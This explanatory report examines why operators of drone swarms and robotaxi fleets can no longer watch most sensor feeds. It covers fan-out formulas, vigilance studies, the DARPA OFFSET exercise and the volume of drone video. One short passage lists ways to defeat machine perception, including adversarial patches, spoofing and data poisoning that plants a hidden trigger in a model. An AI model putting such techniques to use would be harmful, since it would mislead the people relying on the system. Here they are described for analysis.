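# Why Operators Can No Longer Watch the Sensor Feeds of Many Unmanned Systems, and What It Takes to Trust AI Perception

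## What unmanned systems see, and who used to watch it

An unmanned system is a vehicle in the air, on land or at sea with no crew aboard. Either a person controls it remotely or its own software does. Examples include military drones, armed boats and robotaxis. Each vehicle produces a sensor feed, a continuous stream of video, infrared, radar, sonar or lidar data. The operator is the person responsible for one or more of these vehicles while they are in use.

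When a US Air Force Predator drone circled over Afghanistan in 2010, a pilot and a sensor operator in the United States watched its video live, and an analyst at a separate intelligence site was assigned to keep watching that one feed. A person who commands several dozen drones at once instead sees a map of their positions and a list of alerts that software has selected for review, while most of the drones' video goes unwatched.

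### The crew behind a single feed

*The Future of Air Force Motion Imagery Exploitation* (Menthe, Cordova, Rhodes and colleagues at RAND, 2012) describes the older arrangement. A crew near the war zone launched the aircraft, because Predators and the larger Reapers could not yet take off or land automatically. A pilot at a ground control station in the United States then flew it over a satellite link. The sensor operator, usually in the same station, pointed the cameras where the "customer", usually the commander of a ground unit, wanted them.

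The video also went to a separate intelligence organisation with about a dozen sites around the world. Its crews handled what the Air Force calls processing, exploitation and dissemination. They turned the raw data into a usable form, worked out what it showed and sent the result to the people who needed it. On each shift at least one analyst was "eyes-on", watching the video continuously. A second person kept in touch with the pilot, the sensor operator and the ground unit, mostly by typing in chat rooms, and a supervisor oversaw the crew. Official standards called for a crew of seven, but the larger sites usually had only three or four people.

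Keeping this up around the clock took a great many people. RAND's itemised count for one continuous patrol, which needs several aircraft in rotation, comes to as many as 192:

| Group | People | Largest parts |
|---|---|---|
| Mission control | 49 | 10 pilots, 10 sensor operators, 14 administrative staff |
| Launch and recovery | 59 | 53 maintenance staff, 3 pilots, 3 sensor operators |
| Processing, exploitation and dissemination | 84 | 30 video analysts, 23 signals analysts |

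The 30 video analysts outnumber the pilots and sensor operators combined. They fill seven official seats, with a little over four people per seat to cover shifts, leave and illness. The figure of 192 is a maximum, and crews that share a building also share some staff. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges* gives about 170 for the same kind of patrol. It gives about 260 for the high-flying Global Hawk, including some 160 imagery analysts, though the Air Force spokesman who supplied the number warned against comparing the two. The Guardian's *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area* (2015) also lists 30 people in the video crew. The Washington Times (2010) reported that General James Cartwright, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, put the requirement at 19 analysts per Predator.

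Cartwright called the work "Death TV" and a waste of manpower, since analysts stared at the video for hours to find one thing that moved. GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020), a report by the US Congress's audit office, found that the Air Force also had too few pilots and sensor operators to meet its staffing targets. The old arrangement didn't guarantee close attention, but it did put a person in front of the picture before, during and after anything happened, and that person's crew could ask the sensor operator to zoom in or look again.

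### One person, many vehicles

China has published the largest claims for the newer arrangement. Rediff's *One operator, 200 drones* (2026) reports that in January 2026 China's state broadcaster showed a military university's test in which, the broadcaster said, one soldier could control more than 200 drones. The state-owned electronics group CETC claims that one person can control 96, according to Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026). These are counts of drones under command, and a person can command a drone without seeing anything it films. In Ukraine, where such swarms would be most useful, military and industry figures interviewed for Kyiv Post's *Sci-Fi or Battlefield Reality* reported progress, while others thought the technology was still some way off.

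Supervisory control makes these ratios possible: the operator sets goals and handles exceptions instead of steering the machines. Hunt, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Demonstrating Performance Benefits of Human-Swarm Teaming*, built a simulator in which people define goals for a group of robots, monitor progress and overrule decisions they dislike. A guest commentary for the British defence institute RUSI describes a military version, in which the operator issues orders such as "orbit and search this area" and the software handles routine navigation, fuses the feeds and ranks the alerts.

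A research programme of the US defence agency DARPA shows what such an operator might have on screen. *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022) describes a system in which the user drew on a touch surface where the vehicles should gather, then followed their positions on a display and their progress on plots. The user could see the vehicles directly only by looking up at them. "One operator" slightly understates the staffing, though. In the same programme, the team in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) had a commander, an operator, an engineer who looked after the swarm's health, a field operations officer and support staff. None of these roles corresponds to the analyst who watched the feed. The operator reported intelligence to the commander, as well as tracking the swarm and recommending tactics.

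Robotaxis offer the best civil figures. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent, including cars not in motion. The agents respond to requests rather than each watching a share of the fleet. When the driving software meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a request, and an available agent answers, usually within seconds, then returns to the pool. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey questioned several companies about their remote staff. In the replies from Aurora, Tesla, Waymo and others (2026), Tesla says that its remote operators monitor a queue of help requests and cannot connect to a car at will. So if the software misreads a scene and sends no request, no remote agent is prompted to check. Markey told Axios that none of the companies disclosed how often remote staff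 step in (*Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, 2026).

A supervisor may have to approve each action before the machine takes it, or may only be able to veto actions. With only a veto, the machine goes ahead unless the operator stops it, so an operator who is busy with another vehicle has in effect agreed. Approving every action takes time, which is practical with one vehicle but much less so with fifty. May Mobility, another driverless-vehicle company, requires approval for driving choices that would take a car outside its pre-approved behaviour, but its software must still validate the human agent's answer and may reject it. Waymo's software can also reject an agent's advice, and it resolves the vast majority of its own requests before an agent replies.

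### What a person can read from each sensor

The cameras on a Predator or Reaper provide colour video by day and infrared video by day or night. Daylight video needs the least interpretation because it shows colour, shape and markings much as the eye would see them. RAND describes its narrow view as a "soda straw" that covers tens or hundreds of square metres at full detail, so an analyst may see one courtyard clearly but not the next street. Infrared video shows differences in heat, so a person or a running engine stands out in the dark, but paint and lettering mostly disappear.

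Radar sends out radio waves and measures the distance and direction of whatever reflects them. Repeated measurements of the same object form a track. Some radars pick out moving objects by the Doppler shift, the change in an echo's frequency when the object moves towards or away from the radar. Isherwood (2011) reports in *Layering ISR Forces* that the radar on the Air Force's E-3 surveillance aircraft covers 125,000 square miles per sweep. A track does not show what the object is. In *When appearance and motion disagree*, Reifschneider (2026) gives the example of small boats near a port, where radar measures speed and course but cannot distinguish a fishing boat from a boat packed with explosives. Radar can also produce still images, which trained analysts can read even though they look little like photographs.

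Lidar sends out laser pulses, times their reflections, and builds a three-dimensional cloud of points. A person looking at the cloud can usually recognise a cyclist by outline but cannot read a road sign. Sonar uses sound, which travels much further under water than light or radio waves do. Active sonar sends a pulse and listens for the echo, while passive sonar only listens. A trained listener may recognise a type of propeller, but a sonar display means very little to anyone else.

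Militaries also use signals that the target sends. An intercepted radio or radar transmission can reveal where the transmitter is and often what kind it is. Large ships broadcast their name, type and position through the automatic identification system. Crews enter the name and type by hand, so these can be wrong. Small craft need not carry a transponder, and an attacker can switch one off.

No single sensor provides all the information forces need, so they use several in sequence. Isherwood describes a signals aircraft that detects and locates a transmission, then cues other sensors to identify the source. In the Predator years, the identifying sensor was often a camera, and a person looked at the picture.

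### From sensor data to an alert

A perception system is the software that turns sensor data into a list of objects with types, positions and movements. Its central component is a detector, a trained model that finds and labels objects. The detector gives each label a score, typically between 0 and 1, and the system reports only objects whose score exceeds a threshold that someone has chosen. A score of 0.8 can be read as an 80% chance that the label is right only if tests on similar data have shown that about 80% of labels with that score are correct.

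A miss is a real object of interest that the detector does not report. A false alarm is an alert for something that is not an object of interest. Raising the detector's threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group of drones films ten missile launchers among thousands of lorries, sheds and shadows. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector reports nine of the launchers and raises 90 false alarms. At 0.8, it reports six launchers and raises ten false alarms. The higher threshold cuts the operator's list from 99 alerts to 16, but the number of missed launchers rises from one to four.

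A false alarm appears on the screen, where the operator can examine and dismiss it. Nothing appears when the system misses something, so the operator would have to be watching the feed to know that anything was wrong.

### Steering, finding and verifying

The people who worked with a Predator's video feed steered the aircraft, found objects in the video and verified what they were. Automation took over these jobs at different times.

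Software took over steering piece by piece, and only later began to take over the work of finding objects in the sensor feeds. The Predator of 2012 still needed a pilot to land it, whereas Waymo's software now does all the real-time driving. RAND judged in 2012 that automatic target recognition was not ready to relieve analysts, who had to watch all the video the aircraft collected. In 2017 the Pentagon began a serious attempt to hand that work to software, with Project Maven.

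The job that matters most here is human verification, in which a person checks the sensor data to see whether an object is what the software says it is. Clicking "confirm" on a map icon does not qualify, because the icon is the software's conclusion. The old crews verified objects as a by-product of watching them. An analyst who had followed a boat for an hour had some idea of whether its crew behaved like fishermen. Removing the watching to save labour also removes the check, even if nobody decided to abolish it.

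CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* finds that partial autonomy is in use in Ukraine and that human oversight is still critical in decisions to engage. But a person who approves a strike can verify only the objects that reach the screen. Reifschneider describes Houthi attack boats in the Red Sea that carried dummies to pass for crewed fishing craft. If a detector labels such a boat "fishing" and the system raises alerts only for hostile types, the operator never gets a chance to disagree with the label. The operator might have agreed with it anyway, because physical disguise can mislead human lookouts as well as cameras, as Reifschneider notes.

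An enemy can interfere with machine perception in several ways:

- A decoy is a physical object made to be taken for something else, such as a dummy missile launcher.
- An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that an attacker computes so that a detector will miss or mislabel the object carrying it.
- Spoofing means feeding a sensor a false signal, for example a counterfeit satellite-navigation signal that shifts a drone's idea of where it is.
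- Data poisoning means corrupting the data from which a model learns, so that the finished model fails in a way the attacker chose.

An attentive analyst has some chance of spotting a decoy and a better chance of spotting a patch, which often looks like a strange poster to a person. Watching the video helps much less against a false navigation signal, because the video is still genuine. A poisoned model may behave normally until the attacker's trigger appears, and even then an analyst would notice the error only by comparing the model's output with the feed.

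## How many feeds one person can watch

An analyst can notice an odd printed pattern on a lorry only while looking at the feed that shows it. A Predator crew had someone in front of its one feed for the whole shift. An operator with thirty feeds has to be looking at the right one when the pattern appears, while also doing other work.

Most research in this area is about how many vehicles one person can control. The usual measure is fan-out, the number of vehicles one operator can control effectively at the same time. A high fan-out does not mean that one person can monitor that many camera feeds.

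### The fan-out formula

Fan-out depends on two times. Neglect time is how long an operator can leave a vehicle alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to bring its performance back up, including the time to work out what is wrong and choose a command.

Suppose an operator has just finished with one drone. Until its neglect time runs out, the operator is free to deal with other drones, each of which takes one interaction time. The number of other drones that fit into the gap is the neglect time divided by the interaction time. Counting the first drone as well gives:

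*fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1*

If each drone can operate unattended for 300 seconds and each interaction takes 30 seconds, the operator can attend to ten others before going back to the first, so the fan-out is 11.

Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, worked from activity time, which is how long a robot goes on making useful progress after a command. Their formula is activity time divided by interaction time. Activity time consists of the neglect time plus any part of the interaction during which the robot keeps working. If *O* is the share of the interaction time in which the robot is active, then:

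*activity time = neglect time + (O × interaction time)*

Dividing both sides by the interaction time gives a fan-out of neglect time ÷ interaction time, plus *O*. The "plus one" is therefore exact only when *O* is 1, which means the robot works throughout the interaction. A car's *O* is 1 because it keeps moving while the driver steers, but nobody can neglect it for long, so its fan-out is about one. A factory robot's *O* is 0 because it stands idle while someone sets it up, but it may then run for months after a day of setup. A drone usually keeps flying while its operator changes the route, so the plus-one form suits it.

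Neglect time was hard to measure. Olsen and Wood first placed simulated robots at random points, gave them random goals and timed how long they ran before getting stuck. The results were consistently too high. In practice, operators redirected a robot early when they saw trouble ahead, or gave it only short tasks because they didn't trust it with long ones. Neglect time therefore depends on the operator's confidence in the robot as well as its abilities. Olsen and Wood switched to activity time, and estimated fan-out by giving people far more robots than they could use and counting how many were active on average.

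Their volunteers searched an on-screen maze for ten targets, with 18 robots available. "Simple" robots drove straight towards a goal and stopped at the first obstacle. "Bounce" robots glanced off obstacles but got stuck in dead ends, while "plan" robots detected obstacles within a certain radius and worked out a way round them. Each condition was a competition among eight people with cash prizes, because some paid volunteers in earlier runs had made little effort. The average fan-out was:

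| Robot type | 35% obstacles | 22% obstacles | 35% obstacles, low-resolution screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1.46 | 1.84 | 1.12 |
| Bounce | 2.94 | 3.36 | 2.47 |
| Plan | 5.11 | 9.09 | 3.97 |

More capable robots and emptier mazes raised fan-out. The low-resolution screen lowered it, even with the same robots, because the maze no longer fit on the display and people had to scroll. When Olsen and Wood made the bounce robots five times as fast, fan-out fell from 4.44 to 1.62, because a faster robot reaches its next obstacle sooner. These robots never crashed, and Olsen and Wood expect people to trust real ones less, which would shorten the activity time.

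Waymo has about 43 cars per remote agent. If an agent took 30 seconds to handle a request, a figure invented for illustration, then by the formula's rough estimate each car would have to drive for at least 21 minutes between requests.

### When vehicles have to wait

The basic formula describes an operator who always knows at once which vehicle needs help, and vehicles that never need help at the same moment. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, corrected it for waiting. People can solve only one complex problem at a time, so when two vehicles need help together, one of them has to queue. A vehicle may also wait because the operator hasn't realised that anything is wrong. Cummings and Mitchell add both delays to the interaction time:

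*fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1*

Adding 45 seconds of waiting to the earlier example changes 300 ÷ 30 to 300 ÷ 75, which lowers the fan-out from 11 to 5. Cummings and Mitchell offer the result as an upper limit on how many vehicles a person could manage, not an exact prediction.

To measure how long vehicles actually wait, the researchers built a simulator in which one person supervised four aircraft on a mission against enemy air defences. The aircraft flew themselves along planned routes. The operator changed the plan after unexpected events and, in most versions, also gave the commands to arm and fire. Of the twelve participants, nine were officer cadets or serving officers and nine had some flying experience, but none had operated a real drone. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each ran two half-hour missions, one with seven events that called for a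 new plan and one with thirteen.

Cummings and Mitchell also varied how much help people got from the software, with three people using each version:

- The manual version listed the schedule as a table of text.
- The passive version presented the same schedule as a coloured timeline.
- The active version also warned of busy periods ahead and recommended changes.
- The "superactive" version armed and fired the weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds, an arrangement that engineers call management by exception.

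Inattention caused more waiting than queues did. Aircraft waited an average of 35 seconds in queues and 264 seconds because the operator hadn't noticed they needed something. Typically, the operator forgot to fire at a target and left the aircraft circling, or let an aircraft fly into a danger zone without trying to turn it. These lapses caused 63% of all waiting in the quieter mission and 72% in the busier one.

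When Cummings and Mitchell put the waits from the busier mission into the formula, predicted capacity fell by 36% to 67%, depending on the version. It fell least under management by exception, where the software had taken over the most time-critical actions. More help from the software did not always reduce waiting. People with the active version became absorbed in perfecting a schedule in which the software kept flagging faults. They lost track of the aircraft, and queues built up late in the mission when several difficult problems arrived together.

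The percentages are rough because only three people used each version, and Cummings and Mitchell warn against applying them to other tasks. They counted a lapse when an operator did nothing while an aircraft needed help, which may include times when the operator had seen the problem and was still thinking. They also did not test the predicted capacities by giving anyone more than four aircraft. The experiment does show that an aircraft can wait a long time for help even when its operator has nothing else to do. It also understates the difficulty of the job in one respect, because the two screens showed a map, schedules, status messages and a chat box, but no camera pictures that operators had to examine.

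### Why watching is harder than controlling

An operator can reroute a drone a minute late, although it may waste fuel or fly somewhere dangerous in the meantime. The operator can't put off watching its feed in the same way, because a missile launcher may cross the camera's view for only a few seconds before disappearing under trees. If nobody is watching during those seconds, nothing on the live picture afterward will show that the launcher was there.

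A simple calculation illustrates how tight this limit is. Suppose a target stays visible for *T* seconds and a useful glance at one feed takes *g* seconds. An operator who looks at *N* feeds in turn needs *N* × *g* seconds per round. To be sure of returning to each feed before a target disappears, the operator must finish each round within *T* seconds, so *N* can be at most *T* ÷ *g*. With illustrative values of 20 seconds for *T* and four seconds for *g*, one person can cover about five feeds.

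Even five feeds is an optimistic limit. An operator who takes 20 seconds to check all five may return to a feed just as the target is leaving it, so anyone who needs a full four seconds on the target should watch only four feeds. The calculation also leaves no time for moving the eyes between feeds, remembering each drone's task, or answering a message.

Beyond that number, coverage falls quickly. With 50 feeds, a round takes 200 seconds, so the operator has a one in ten chance of looking at a target that is visible for 20 seconds.

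The number of feeds one person can watch depends heavily on the target and the camera. A drone flying at 20 metres a second, with a camera that takes in 100 metres of ground along its path, passes a parked vehicle in five seconds. If each glance takes four seconds, the operator can watch one such feed. Threats at sea can develop more slowly. Reifschneider points out that an attack boat doing 40 knots covers five nautical miles in under eight minutes. In that time, an operator could glance at more than a hundred feeds. But a glance may show only that a boat is there. If it takes a minute to judge whether the figures on deck are fishermen or dummies, the same operator can cover seven feeds.

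The operator also has to split time between watching feeds and controlling drones. In the first fan-out example, the operator spends 30 seconds on each of 11 drones, or 330 seconds in total. That equals the 300 seconds of neglect plus the 30 of interaction, so the operator has no time left to look at video. Cummings and Mitchell cite earlier studies in which performance dropped markedly once people were busy for more than 70% of the time. Staying below that level would cut the 11 drones to seven and leave the operator about two minutes in every five and a half for everything else, including the feeds.

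### What people miss on a single screen

The glance calculation also overestimates how many targets people find, because it counts a target as found whenever someone looks at the right feed. Experiments on security screening and surveillance suggest that people miss many targets that are in view.

*Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness?* (Näsholm, Rohlfing and Sauer, 2014) reviews earlier research showing that detection tends to get worse the longer a person watches, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. It has been found in train drivers looking out for signals and in operators of closed-circuit television (CCTV). In an experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, people looked for someone reaching for a gun as opposed to a hairdryer. Their detection rate fell over time when the picture was degraded, but not when it was clear. Drone operators often see a degraded picture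 because their radio link is weak. Many researchers attribute the decline in performance to the mental effort of sustained attention, while others attribute it to boredom, which would fit General Cartwright's description of the Predator analysts' work as "Death TV".

People also miss more targets when targets are rare. Näsholm and colleagues cite a simulated baggage-screening task by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, who changed how often a bag contained a target:

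| Share of bags with a target | Targets missed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

The bags had not become harder to read. People who rarely find anything seem to get used to finding nothing. A drone's camera may go for hours without showing a launcher, so targets are probably as rare for its operator as in the bottom row of this table, or rarer. Baggage images and drone video differ too much for the 30% to transfer directly. As a rough illustration, though, an operator with 50 feeds who looked at one target in ten and missed 30% of those would find 7% of the targets.

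Näsholm and colleagues tested whether people watching for suspicious behaviour would notice something they didn't expect. They recruited 88 infantry soldiers who monitored CCTV as part of their duties and 88 students and staff from a British university who had never done so. They excluded five people who had not followed the instructions, which left 171. Each participant played the role of a security operator, watching a single screen and describing anything threatening aloud as if to a colleague at the scene.

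Participants watched footage of an alley that ran for about two minutes for some and about 43 minutes for others. It always ended with the same 50-second scene, in which four people scuffled, appeared to deal drugs and stole a bicycle. About 30 seconds into the scene, a woman walked into the background and was in view for nine seconds. In one version she put a parcel on the ground, looked straight into the camera and left. In the other she wore a pirate costume, with an eye patch and a parrot on her shoulder.

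In the questionnaire afterwards, 66% of the participants failed to report her. The pirate was missed by 79% and the woman with the parcel by 55%, so relevance to the task helped, but more than half still missed someone leaving a suspicious package in a public place. The soldiers did no better than the students, although they had between one and 19 years of CCTV experience, which Näsholm and colleagues estimated at roughly 250 hours of monitoring on average.

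Forgetting does not explain the result, because the descriptions that participants gave while watching showed a similar pattern. The woman was not hard to see either, since all 20 people in a pilot test found her when Näsholm and colleagues told them what to look for. Psychologists use the term inattentional blindness for this failure to notice something plainly visible while paying attention to something else. Expertise offers limited protection. In a study by Drew, Võ and Wolfe, 83% of experienced radiologists who were searching chest scans for nodules overlooked a picture of a gorilla in the same scans.

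This evidence applies most directly to surprises, such as a parcel that nobody mentioned in the briefing or a boat whose crew never moves. An analyst ordered to find a particular type of launcher is more like the 20 people in the pilot test than the 171 in the main experiment, and can do well while the picture is clear and their attention holds. The 66% figure also combines the short and long recordings, so it is evidence about divided attention more than about fatigue. Putting several feeds on one screen would make surprises easier to miss, because an event on one feed draws attention away from the rest, just as the bicycle theft did.

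### One commander and a hundred robots

A field exercise in November 2021 appears to contradict the low numbers. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* The exercise was the last in OFFSET (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), the DARPA programme behind the swarm displays described earlier, and took place in a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. One commander sent small drones and wheeled robots through the streets to gather intelligence, find an important target and secure it.

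Before a mission, the team prepared a plan of "tactics", such as surveying the outside of a building or cordoning off an area. The commander started parts of the plan and added tactics as information came in, but did not steer any of the vehicles. Software chose suitable vehicles nearby, which planned their own routes and returned to the launch area when their batteries ran low. In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* (2024), Adams compares this to a quarterback choosing a play and making small adjustments.

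The busiest well-documented shift, on 16 November, began with 91 real vehicles. The commander launched 74 of them in the first 35 minutes, many more than once. The team then added 30 simulated vehicles, which looked and behaved much the same on the commander's display. Over two hours, the commander used 103 different vehicles, but fewer were at work at any one moment because the drones' batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes and many vehicles dropped out when they met simulated enemies. On another day the team set out 140 real vehicles and added 50 simulated ones, but two commanders shared the work.

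Adams and colleagues estimated the commanders' workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise, and counted a score of 60 or more out of 100 as overload. Of 12,181 usable estimates from 12 shifts, 377, or about 3%, reached that level. Two-thirds of the shifts included some overload. During the 35 minutes when visitors were watching, 16% of the estimates showed overload. The longest continuous overload came the next day and lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, while the communications network kept failing and the commander was trying to get the system working again. The commanders reported only moderate workload, and Adams and colleagues conclude that the commanders could complete their missions despite these peaks.

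The result is compatible with the fan-out formula. Olsen and Wood's users dealt with robots one at a time, whereas an OFFSET commander could send a whole group with one tactic. Suppose a command takes 30 seconds and sets ten vehicles to work. The interaction time per vehicle is then three seconds, and with 300 seconds of neglect the fan-out rises from 11 to 101. Commanding drones as a group does not reduce the work of checking their video, because ten drones that receive one command still produce ten different pictures, and a person has to look at each one.

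The saving lasted only while commanders could rely on the software to choose vehicles. In some shifts, the software could not distinguish real drones from simulated ones when assigning tasks. One commander then had to pick simulated drones by hand, knowing that a mistake might launch a real one near the safety crew, and described feeling "red lined". The commander also singled out a backlog in the position data, which left the display at least half a minute behind. "We were flying blind," the commander said, though the vehicles' cameras still worked.

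Both commanders were system developers who had joined the project in 2017 and used the interface three to eight hours a week. Other people swapped batteries, monitored safety and managed the vehicles, and a team member often told the commander which building to survey next. The finding that one trained person could direct the swarm still holds, but an ordinary soldier might find it considerably harder.

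The workload estimates have a larger gap because Adams and colleagues could not measure visual workload. The commander's virtual-reality headset left no room for an eye tracker, so they used an average value from a model of one person supervising a single aircraft. One of the two commanders rated vision as the largest contributor to overall workload, at 35%. The study therefore provides little evidence about visual workload, the demand that matters most for watching feeds.

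The commander's headset showed a three-dimensional model of the town, which the commander could turn, enlarge and move around in. Icons marked the vehicles, and pointing at one brought up its type, equipment, battery level, current task and whether it was still in contact. Side panels listed the active tactics and known hazards. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023), which covers the same system, describes how a central program passed the vehicles' telemetry (their reports of position and condition) to this display. The commander worked in an upstairs room without a view of the swarm, usually standing, and could hear the drones take off but not the ground robots moving. The interface in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* showed similar information, and most of its screen was a view of the terrain, the forces on it and the mission plan.

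Objects that the swarm discovered also appeared as icons on the commander's display, which showed only the most relevant ones unless the commander asked for more. DARPA represented enemies, civilians, explosives and clues with AprilTags, printed black-and-white squares that a camera can read much like a QR code. A vehicle read the tag and software looked up what it stood for, so nobody had to identify an object from its appearance. This made the exercise much easier than a real operation. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a system which had to recognise real objects would make more mistakes, and that showing its degree of confidence could add to the commander's workload, though they say the size of the increase is a matter for speculation.

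The exercise is good evidence that one person can direct about a hundred robots, but not that one person can inspect their feeds. More recent work on controlling swarms doesn't show this either. In *Body-Motion Control of a Simulated Aerial Swarm from a First-Person View* (September 2026), 14 people steered a simulated swarm through obstacle courses, using either upper-body movements or a conventional hand-held transmitter. Their headsets showed the view from one drone at the rear, so each person guided the whole swarm by watching a single feed.

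The OFFSET team tried live video in earlier exercises. Outdoors, the video was of little use because its quality was low, bandwidth was limited, and vehicles kept losing contact. Robots could not send any video from inside buildings. Adams and colleagues expect that a commander could use a limited number of feeds, but that even a few would increase the workload.

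## Why most of the data never reaches a person

OFFSET's radio links could not carry much live video, so its commanders could not have watched much of it even with unlimited attention. Armed forces with better links record far more video than their analysts have time to watch.

### More video than analysts

In 2010, Lieutenant General David Deptula, then the US Air Force's intelligence chief, warned that the service would find itself "swimming in sensors and drowning in data" (Air Force Magazine, *Will the Air Force Drown in Data?*, 2012), a problem that a new kind of camera was about to make much worse.

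Gorgon Stare, a wide-area camera system that the Air Force began to deploy on Reapers in 2011, covers several square kilometres at two frames a second. Software can cut ten or more video windows out of that picture, each showing about as much ground as a Predator's camera. ARGUS, a system then in development, could supply 65 windows. In its 2012 study, RAND put the number of such views at fewer than 60 and reported a projection of nearly 4,000 by 2015. At the old rate of 30 analysts per view, the Air Force would have needed 117,000 people, about a third of its active-duty strength. RAND called this figure a fictitious "scare number". With minimum-size crews, the Air Force would still have needed roughly half as many people, far more than the 4,750 or so who did all the processing and analysis for its remotely piloted aircraft in 2011.

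About ten years into the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, Lieutenant General Larry James, who later held Deptula's post, said that Gorgon Stare and a similar system called Blue Devil produced 53 terabytes a day. He equated this to 12 years of video, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. To watch it all on the day it was recorded, the Air Force would need to fill nearly 4,400 seats around the clock, which would take about 19,000 people at a little over four per seat.

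The Navy had trouble even getting data to its analysts. Porche, Wilson, Johnson and colleagues at RAND (2014), in *Data Flood*, estimated that as little as 5% of what its surveillance systems collected reached the analysts who needed it. That is a low-end figure rather than an average. Slow links to ships were a large part of the problem. Many files also had no tags describing their contents, so an analyst might have to download several large images to find the right one. Analysts commonly said that they spent 80% of their time looking for the right data and 20% looking at it. (*Data Flood* dates Deptula's warning to 2012, but the article it cites appeared in January 2010.)

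The Navy did not plan to hire more analysts, so Porche and colleagues used a year of operational data to model better ways of sharing the work. In the model, analysts interpreted more images on time when each task went to whoever was free, anywhere in the world, than when it went to someone nearby. But as the number of surveillance drones rose, analysts fell behind even with worldwide sharing.

The largest staffing estimate is for satellite imagery, not drone video. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) is the main US agency for analysing imagery. In June 2017 its director, Robert Cardillo, said it would need eight million analysts to examine by hand the commercial satellite imagery it expected over the next 20 years. Breaking Defense's *Cardillo* (2017) prints the speech. He repeated the number later that year in NGA's *Small Satellites Big Data* and said that hiring so many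 people was clearly not viable. Federal News Network gives six million, so the estimate is only a rough one. Cardillo complained separately that drone video left "a great deal of useful data unexploited and undiscovered", and he wanted software to take over 75% of analysts' tasks.

### What Ukraine collects

Ukraine now provides the best public figures. Matlack and Gill, in *Teaching Humans in the Loop*, expect Ukraine to produce seven million drones in 2026, many of which will fly only once. President Zelensky also set a goal of 50,000 unmanned ground vehicles for that year, according to TWZ's *Inside the Effort to Build Ukraine's Ground Robot Arsenal*.

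Much of the video goes into DELTA, the software that Ukrainian forces use to share a picture of the battlefield. The defence ministry says DELTA hosts more than 75,000 video streams a day and can automatically detect targets in them (Censor.NET, *Over 6,600 enemy targets hit daily in DELTA combat system*, 2026). Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, told the Guardian that he receives 12 to 15 terabytes of raw drone video every day, according to Dnes.bg's *Ukraine Has Become the Largest Laboratory for Military AI* (2026), a Bulgarian summary of an American article.

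In March 2026 Ukraine opened an archive of more than two million hours of combat footage to allied governments and companies. One person watching 2,000 hours a year would need more than a thousand years to get through it. The archive also grows by over five terabytes a day, according to Ritters (2026), in *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab*. Much of this footage is useful mainly for training software. Zavadska (2026), in *Ukraine War Videos Become Training Ground for Military AI*, reports that more than 500,000 hours went into one training dataset for NATO and Ukrainian users.

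People still watch much of the live video, however. A project leader at the drone maker TAF Industries describes the routine in RBC-Ukraine's *UAV Developer Explains How Machine Vision Eases the Load on Reconnaissance Drone Operators* (2026). Experienced crews fly over the same sector for months and compare the live picture with the previous mission, looking for fresh tracks or new trenches. If a tired operator misses something, analysts at the command post can watch the video again. As a backup, software highlights shapes that resemble vehicles or camouflaged positions.

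This is a manufacturer's account, but it suggests that people can keep watching the feeds where an army supplies enough crews. That takes many people. Brovdi says that Russia's drone forces grew from 86,000 to 114,000 people between January and May 2026, according to Kyiv Independent's *Russia 'ripping off' Ukraine's drone forces success* (2026). His figure is for an enemy's forces and includes people who don't watch video.

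According to UNN's *The Ministry of Defense stated that AI saves up to 90%* (2026), Ukraine's defence ministry says AI saves analysts up to 90% of the time they spend finding signs of the enemy in photos and video. If so, part of the saving presumably comes from footage that people no longer search themselves.

### One hundred streams on one satellite channel

A high-definition picture has about two million pixels. At 24 bits per pixel and 30 pictures a second, uncompressed video has a bitrate (the number of bits it needs each second) of about 1.5 gigabits per second (Gbit/s). Compression software reduces this by sending a full picture only occasionally and just the changes in between. When a drone turns, nearly the whole picture changes at once, so the software has to send more bits or discard fine detail. Discarding detail can erase a distant launcher, which may be only a few pixels across.

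General James's figures give a rough idea of bitrates in practice. Storing 12 years of video in 53 terabytes takes about 1.1 megabits per second (Mbit/s) for each stream. He also said the Air Force's high-definition systems produced six petabytes a day, or 80 years of video, which is about 19 Mbit/s.

For the link, Porche and colleagues list a satellite channel that Navy analysts use at sea. Its nominal capacity is 50 Mbit/s, of which 40 is usable. The channel serves ships, not a drone swarm, but it shows what a good military satellite link could carry at the time. The table compares it with what 100 vehicles might send:

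| What each vehicle sends | Mbit/s per vehicle | Mbit/s for 100 vehicles | Vehicles that fit in 40 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-definition video | 19 | 1,900 | 2 |
| Lower-quality video | 1.1 | 110 | 36 |
| Detections and a few image crops | 0.008 | 0.8 | about 5,000 |

The last row uses invented but plausible sizes for what each vehicle sends, with one 200-byte report every second and one 50-kilobyte cropped image every minute. The 100 high-definition streams would fill 48 such channels, but the reports and images from all 100 vehicles take less capacity than one lower-quality video.

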